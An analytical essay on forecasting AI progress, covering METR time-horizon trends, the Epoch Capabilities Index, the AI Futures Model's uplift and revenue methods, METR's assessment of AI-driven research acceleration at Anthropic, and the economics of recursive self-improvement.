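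*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a 30-minute task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% time horizon. If *b* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the gap that Huxiu reported for GPT-6 Astra.

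A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours when METR first measured it, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

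METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, in that they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR times people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### How fast time horizons are growing

The original paper found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same rate over the whole period, but a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days since 2024. The faster recent rate is partly due to the change in tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

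The table gives METR's readings from that update, plus the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
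| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The top of the last interval is 12 times the bottom, a gap of about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra, who now works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the task set has few very long tasks and the best models can already do most of them. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

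In November, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates too. Huxiu had put Astra's time horizon at 12 hours, so published figures for the same model can still differ severalfold.

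Independent checks suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at the recent rate. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the growth rate.

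Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, even if the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' time horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so a trend that includes those years partly reflects a one-time gain.

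### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

Forecasters can extend the ECI as a straight line, but they can't tell from the line what a model scoring 190 could do. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. A rise from 130 to 145 might be a much larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 145 to 160. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model, on tasks from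 Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### What time horizon would amount to full automation?

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose an endpoint. Suppose a model has an 80% time horizon of one hour and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon has to double 11 times, which takes 44 months if each doubling takes four months and 77 months at the original rate of seven months per doubling. Requiring a horizon of three years instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

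Nobody knows how long a time horizon is required. An AI with a horizon of a few weeks might be enough if a company could split its projects into pieces of that length. But a model could pass every well-defined year-long test and still fail at work where the goal keeps changing and other people have to agree. Lifland and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

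Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference between benchmarks and real work using data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. Faisal reports Naam's results as 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Other people's estimates for the same models, based on ECI scores, were 33 and 41 times longer.

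If real work were always 33 times harder in this sense, it would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. But five months is a short period, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how many tasks are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. With *b* at 0.6, if 10% of the tasks that staff assign are impossible, the measured 80% horizon falls to about a third of its true value.

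### The curve that reaches infinity

The AI 2027 team got around the problem of the finite requirement by assuming that the time horizon could grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. An AI that could do projects of any length as well as people do would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Faster-than-exponential growth is somewhat plausible, since someone who can run a two-year project probably needs few new skills to run a four-year one.

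The trouble is how much such a curve decides in advance. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for *n* doublings is

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Eleven doublings now take 27 months instead of 44. An infinite number would take only 40 months, so the forecast reaches an infinite time horizon by then, whatever today's horizon is. If today's horizon were one minute instead of one hour, the forecast date would be 24 months later under steady doubling but only six months later under this curve.

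This was a central complaint of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), in which a computational physicist examined the roughly 300 lines of code behind the AI 2027 dates. He argued that the forecasters had no sound reason for the curve, that even their "exponential" version wasn't really exponential, and that the model left out important variables. He also thought their more elaborate method, which added up the time needed to close a list of gaps between benchmarks and real coding, was worse than simply extending the trend.

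Few data points are available to distinguish steady doubling from accelerating growth. METR's longer trend, which starts in 2019, uses 17 record-setting models on the old tasks and 11 on the new ones, and a gently accelerating curve looks much like a steady exponential over such a short period. In March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity. Doublings have become faster since then, as the AI 2027 team expected, but a one-time boost would look the same. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the compute. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

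Other writers accepted much of the critique but drew different conclusions from it. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had already set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and released a revised model that June. titotal said the revision met some of his objections but not most. Lifland and his co-authors answered that theirs was still the "least bad" published model, and that publishing it had let others find its faults.

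That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but a weak reason to believe its dates. Titotal was right to object to the curve, because the forecast dates depend mostly on whether the forecaster assumes that curve.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The team replaced its old code with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model simulates a leading company in four steps:

1. It projects the company's compute and its number of human researchers.
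2. It combines human and AI coding work with compute for experiments and "research taste", which is skill at choosing what to try. The result is a rate of algorithmic progress.
3. It uses that rate to update the company's effective compute, which determines how much of the coding AI can do.
4. It feeds the extra coding work back into step 2 and repeats.

The forecaster enters a range of values for each input. The program draws from those ranges many times, and the spread of the resulting dates is the forecast. The same simulation continues past the Automated Coder to estimate how quickly automated research would lead to more capable AI.

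The simulation needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, which nobody can measure directly. Forecasters originally set this number by choosing a time horizon. Since August 2026 they can also use uplift or revenue, and each of the three authors chooses their own weights for the three methods.

### Working out a date from uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so Lifland and colleagues subtract 1 and assume that what remains grows exponentially. They recommend this as the best simple model for dating the Automated Coder. It needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were:

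- Uplift is 2x now.
- Uplift minus 1 doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x.

Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, which gives May 2028. In the table, one number changes at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
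| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2x now | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4x now | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 4.25 | 42 months | February 2030 |
| 32x is needed | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters least. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, which is an advantage over the time horizon method, where the requirement might be weeks, years or infinite. The doubling time matters a lot because the whole wait is proportional to it. Present uplift matters most when it is low. Starting from 1.2x instead of 2x adds a year, because the method subtracts 1 from the uplift, leaving 0.2 instead of 1, a fivefold difference.

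The two most important numbers are also the least certain. Estimates of recent uplift range from 1.04x in a METR experiment, a figure METR thinks is too low, to 4x in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders can't easily narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

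The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But the later survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the long-term trend on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Lifland and colleagues recalculated as if a model that good had arrived when the trend predicted, which lengthens the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months.

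Staff probably overstate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the gain (uplift minus 1) by the same factor, the estimated doubling time doesn't change. The estimate would be too short only if their exaggeration were growing, which is possible in a company where enthusiasm for AI is growing. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought progress felt slower than the surveys implied.

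In the full model, AI also speeds up the research that improves it, and uplift starts to grow faster than exponentially shortly before full automation. Titotal's objection also applies here, but it is weaker because the trend is roughly exponential until close to the milestone. The assumption therefore changes the date much less than it does for time horizons.

### Working out a date from revenue

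The revenue method assumes that customers' spending on AI rises predictably with its capability. Revenue at the leading AI company has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecaster guesses what the company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder, and the model converts that figure into an ECI score.

Suppose the leading company has annual revenue of $50 billion and the forecaster chooses a threshold of $1 trillion, both invented figures. Revenue would have to grow 20-fold. The authors expect it to grow five- to sevenfold a year at first. At sixfold a year, reaching $1 trillion would take 20 months, and reaching a $5 trillion threshold would take 31.

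Companies publish revenue figures, so forecasts based on revenue have a firmer starting point than those based on uplift, but revenue is much less closely tied to coding. A company can raise its revenue by giving customers a larger share of its chips or by charging more, without improving its models. It could also automate its own engineers while earning little from customers.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. This made him somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating what they implied. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but the methods aren't independent, because he chose the inputs for all three and all three rely on the same forecast of effective compute. The authors also say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his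 inputs for it.

### Why the medians moved

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The April 2025 figures are for slightly different milestones. Kokotajlo's is for AGI, and Lifland's is for a "superhuman coder", which is similar to an Automated Coder but a little more capable.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
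| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December 2025 dates were later mainly because of the new model. The team decided that the old model had been too optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

The move back came mainly from new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's new tasks and the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters had thought time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed his estimate to four months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to cut the 80% time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also supported an earlier date, having reached a rate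 of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The team gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner.

These are good reasons to expect faster progress, but the cut from three years to one changes what the milestone requires. Kokotajlo made that change after seeing a good model, which is reasonable, but no measurement showed that one year was enough, and it means the requirement shifted as models improved.

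The August change was smaller. The uplift and revenue methods gave dates close to those from time horizons, and Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier still because events seemed to be running at about 75% of the speed in AI 2027. Lifland set his median later than the model's result to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. He had also done this in 2025, choosing 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, and he now thinks he was right to adjust. Halstead, making his first forecast, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, lower than the model's 70%.

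Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years between December 2025 and August 2026. His 80% range in August was wider than that, running from January 2027 to April 2030. The group revised its forecasts again in November.

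## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The group changed its forecasts in November because of new evidence on how much AI already speeds up the companies that build it, which forecasters had mostly guessed at before. Uplift, or how much faster people work with AI, is easy to confuse with acceleration, or how much faster overall AI progress is than before. Acceleration is smaller because progress also depends on compute, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster. If AI makes a company's researchers four times as fast, its models might improve only one and a half times as fast.

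### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which open-source developers could use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their coding issues. AI made them about 20% slower, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of this error to the developers' inexperience with AI tools, which is no longer a problem at an AI company.

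METR's 2026 follow-up produced the 1.04x figure, which is at the low end of recent estimates of uplift. Kwa explains that by then developers so strongly preferred working with AI that METR could no longer run a proper trial, in which they would be randomly assigned to work without it some of the time.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents reported a median speed-up of 3x from AI, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4x to 2x. Speed can rise more than value because people spend some of the time they save on work that wasn't worth doing before. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of these figures.

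Anthropic's staff have reported much larger productivity gains, with a median of 4x in March 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that, taken literally, this figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. He considered that very unlikely.

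### How much research is eight times as much code?

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried to work out what this implies for research, which also involves thinking, writing and running experiments.

His simplest model multiplies two inputs, code and everything else, and weights each by the share of time it took before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, a researcher's output rises by

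*U* = *M*ᵝ

where β is the share of time that went on coding. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

Uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved much of their time away from coding, so each remaining hour of coding must produce about 23 times as much code to reach the eightfold total, and uplift is 2.75x. If code is a very good substitute, researchers will have spent nearly all their time on it, and uplift is 3.07x.

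Kwa converted the uplift in researchers' labour into research speed with a formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45. A 2.83x uplift therefore makes research 2.83⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.77, times as fast. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress and training compute for the other half, AI progress overall would be only about 1.4 times as fast, so an eightfold increase in code is compatible with quite a modest speed-up.

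The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers' changes were somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. That lowers uplift to about 2x in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand; for example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check.

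Kwa still thought uplift from coding agents alone was probably over 2x, with 2.5x a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagreed. He pointed out that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter. AI already wrote most of the code before that jump, so its tendency to write longer code is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

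On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment that tried to measure acceleration itself. Over eleven weeks from mid-August, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

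The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators had scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. The evaluators compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
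|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not be surprising) |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in about two. The unreleased models matter to this estimate because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's previous published estimate was about 1.7x.

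The interval of 1.5x to 2.8x understates the uncertainty in the main estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and different assumptions produced the range from 1.1x to 2.9x. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem Lewis raised about indexes of this kind. Their steps aren't equal, so a slope that doubles on one scale might hardly change on another.

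METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Most of the METR team settled on about twice the earlier pace for well-specified tasks. Their judgement also drew on the evidence they found most informative, most of which Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could show other labs how to go faster. That reason is believable, but the redactions still leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

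### What AI was doing in the research

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

AI could speed up research by letting researchers try more ideas. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

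AI was still mostly helping people do research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of the evidence comes from tasks that a program or another model can grade, which are the tasks AI does best. A company could double its progress on such tasks while improving much more slowly at messy work.

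### Anthropic's own reports and its threshold

Before November, outsiders depended largely on what Anthropic chose to publish. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

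In April, Anthropic said the speed-up was "well short" of a doubling. In August, its public report described the speed-up as significant but still short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97x. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

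METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic built it into its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the policy's two conditions for dramatic acceleration. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the reason must plausibly be automation rather than extra compute or another input. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra took METR's findings to show that it already had, and Anthropic has since said that it did.

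The doubling METR reported doesn't quite settle whether the first condition is met, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. METR warned that progress in that period might have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than the rate in that period, for example, the doubled rate would be only 1.67 times the fastest earlier one.

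### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger uplift for researchers. She gets there in three steps:

1. Capability depends on effective compute. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
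2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. That means 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human staff numbers keep growing at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the faster pace. After several months of this, the uplift needed might be about 10x.

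The first step is to run AI 2027's progress multiplier calculation backwards, from total growth to the speed of algorithmic progress. To double total growth, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of it, as that scenario assumes, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds.

A 10x uplift in this sense is far more than having ten times as many researchers, since a team of ten spends time coordinating and seldom does ten times the work of one person. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, with everything they do sped up equally.

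Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in October, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but the polls are a poor check on her estimate because even a large error in the uplift has only a small effect on acceleration. The table applies her first two steps, assuming that algorithms previously supplied half of the growth.

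| Overall acceleration from AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.5x | 2x | 4x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

If staff overstated their uplift threefold and the real figure was 4x, acceleration would still be 1.5x, well within the range METR considers plausible. The table also shows that the required uplift depends heavily on how much of a roughly twofold speedup is attributed to AI. An acceleration of 1.3x needs an uplift of only 2.6x, close to Kwa's estimate from the July code figures.

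### Could something else explain the acceleration?

The doubts about METR's conclusion are mostly about the cause. Few critics deny that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, that Anthropic had simply caught up with something OpenAI did earlier. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and the change is visible even in public models. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as in early 2024, but each company has doubled its speed only once.

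This explanation fits the 1.4x figure for all developers, because that comparison includes OpenAI, whose progress had already sped up in the period it starts from. The coding agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's speedup, so a faster pace can last without much help from AI. METR also thinks other factors influenced the start of Anthropic's acceleration, but it disagrees with nostalgebraist about what has sustained the pace since then. METR thinks it is AI, though Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Anthropic's faster trend should stay roughly straight if nostalgebraist is right, but steepen again if AI is the main cause and keeps improving. It might take several more models to tell.

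Another possibility is that part of the acceleration was a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data quite well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in the trend. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is smaller but still present.

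*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a more damaging objection. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. Under Greenblatt's formula, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes 7.4 times the labour (3 to the power of 1/0.55) if compute for experiments stays on its old path, but only 3 times the labour if that compute also triples. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for growth in experimental compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

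Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders have no good way to check it. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. Whether the speedup comes from AI or from extra compute matters for a forecast, even if AI is an indirect cause because it made the chips more useful to buy. Software can raise the uplift of every researcher at once, whereas extra compute for experiments takes money and chips, which are limited. Tadepalli adds that if extra compute is the cause, limits on research compute would be a more effective form of regulation.

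Later METR tests of public models, published by Kinniment and colleagues on November 20, also provide some evidence of rapid improvement in the skills used in AI research. This evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's records, but it can't show how much of the improvement AI caused.

### Why Superhuman AI Researcher moved to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it implied an acceleration of 1.7x from AI alone. Attributing 80% of the extra speed in the measured 1.9x to AI gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. Greenblatt had also expected much less, between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz had not expected them to be surprised, since Anthropic had published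 an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier.

In August, Kokotajlo put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, every forecaster in the group thought one was likely to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change, and the forecasters checked its implications in several ways.

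| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

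The last date comes from the group's full simulation, in which automation speeds up further automation. Keeping only the runs that match a result so unlikely under the model also selects the model's most extreme settings. When the group also required the runs to show a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, the date moved later because those runs had been improving less steeply. The other methods agree fairly well, but they all start from METR's estimate or figures Anthropic supplied, so an error in either could shift several dates together.

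How much a forecaster should update on METR's estimate depends on how much she trusts it, since she can't see the best evidence for it. Suppose she initially put a 4% chance on an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7x, and METR would report such a figure half the time if it were true. Her probability should rise to 29% if METR would also report it 5% of the time when it was false, or to 68% if METR would make that error only 1% of the time. Lifland and colleagues had further evidence, and they suspect that their model was wrong, in which case the initial 4% was too low.

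Their revision depends more on what caused the acceleration than on its exact size. If the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled but AI accounts for less than half of the extra speed, as Tadepalli calculates, then AI has sped it up by less than 1.5x. The recent trend would still point to an earlier date than the group gave in August, since capabilities have improved faster whatever the cause. But there would be much less evidence that AI can keep raising that pace by itself.

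## Would automated research make progress run away?

Forecasters often conflate the claim that AI might soon do all of AI research with the claim that progress might then keep getting faster until it produces superintelligence. Only the second claim describes an intelligence explosion, and it could be false even if AI automates research next year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress wouldn't necessarily run away even if AI could design better AI. Each improvement might make the next one harder to find by more than it improves the AI's ability to find it. The mathematician I. J. Good assumed otherwise in 1965, when he wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, so that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The paper uses "self-sustaining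 acceleration" for progress that speeds up even though the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. This is the usual test of whether AI alone could keep the process going.

### How the feedback model works

Most forecasters start from a model that economists use for innovation. Call the level of AI software *A*. Software here means algorithms, training data and everything else apart from chips, and *A* doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Call research effort *E*. Then, apart from a constant,

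growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 1, a company that has made its software twice as good needs twice as many researchers to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

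While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *E* grows with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *A* in place of *E* gives

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ − β)

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

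If λ is 1.2 and β is 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last (2⁻⁰·²). But researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, and compute is fixed, effort grows only with the square root of labour. This halves the effective λ to 0.6, so each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last (2⁰·⁴).

| Doubling | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.6 |
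|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Second | 3.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Fifth | 2.3 months | 12.1 months |
| Tenth | 1.1 months | 48.5 months |
| All ten | 23 months | 188 months |

Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times better, take less than two years in one case and almost 16 in the other. But after two doublings the cases are less than two months apart, so the early months of automated research might not show which kind of growth had begun.

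With λ at 1.2, the model also predicts infinitely many doublings within 31 months. Nobody expects this. There is a limit to what chips can do, so λ must eventually fall below β, but the model can still be a good guide until then. Nobody knows how far that limit is above the level of the first automated researchers.

### What past research implies about the returns

Forecasters usually combine the two exponents into one number, *r* = λ/β, the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. An explosion can happen only if *r* is above 1.

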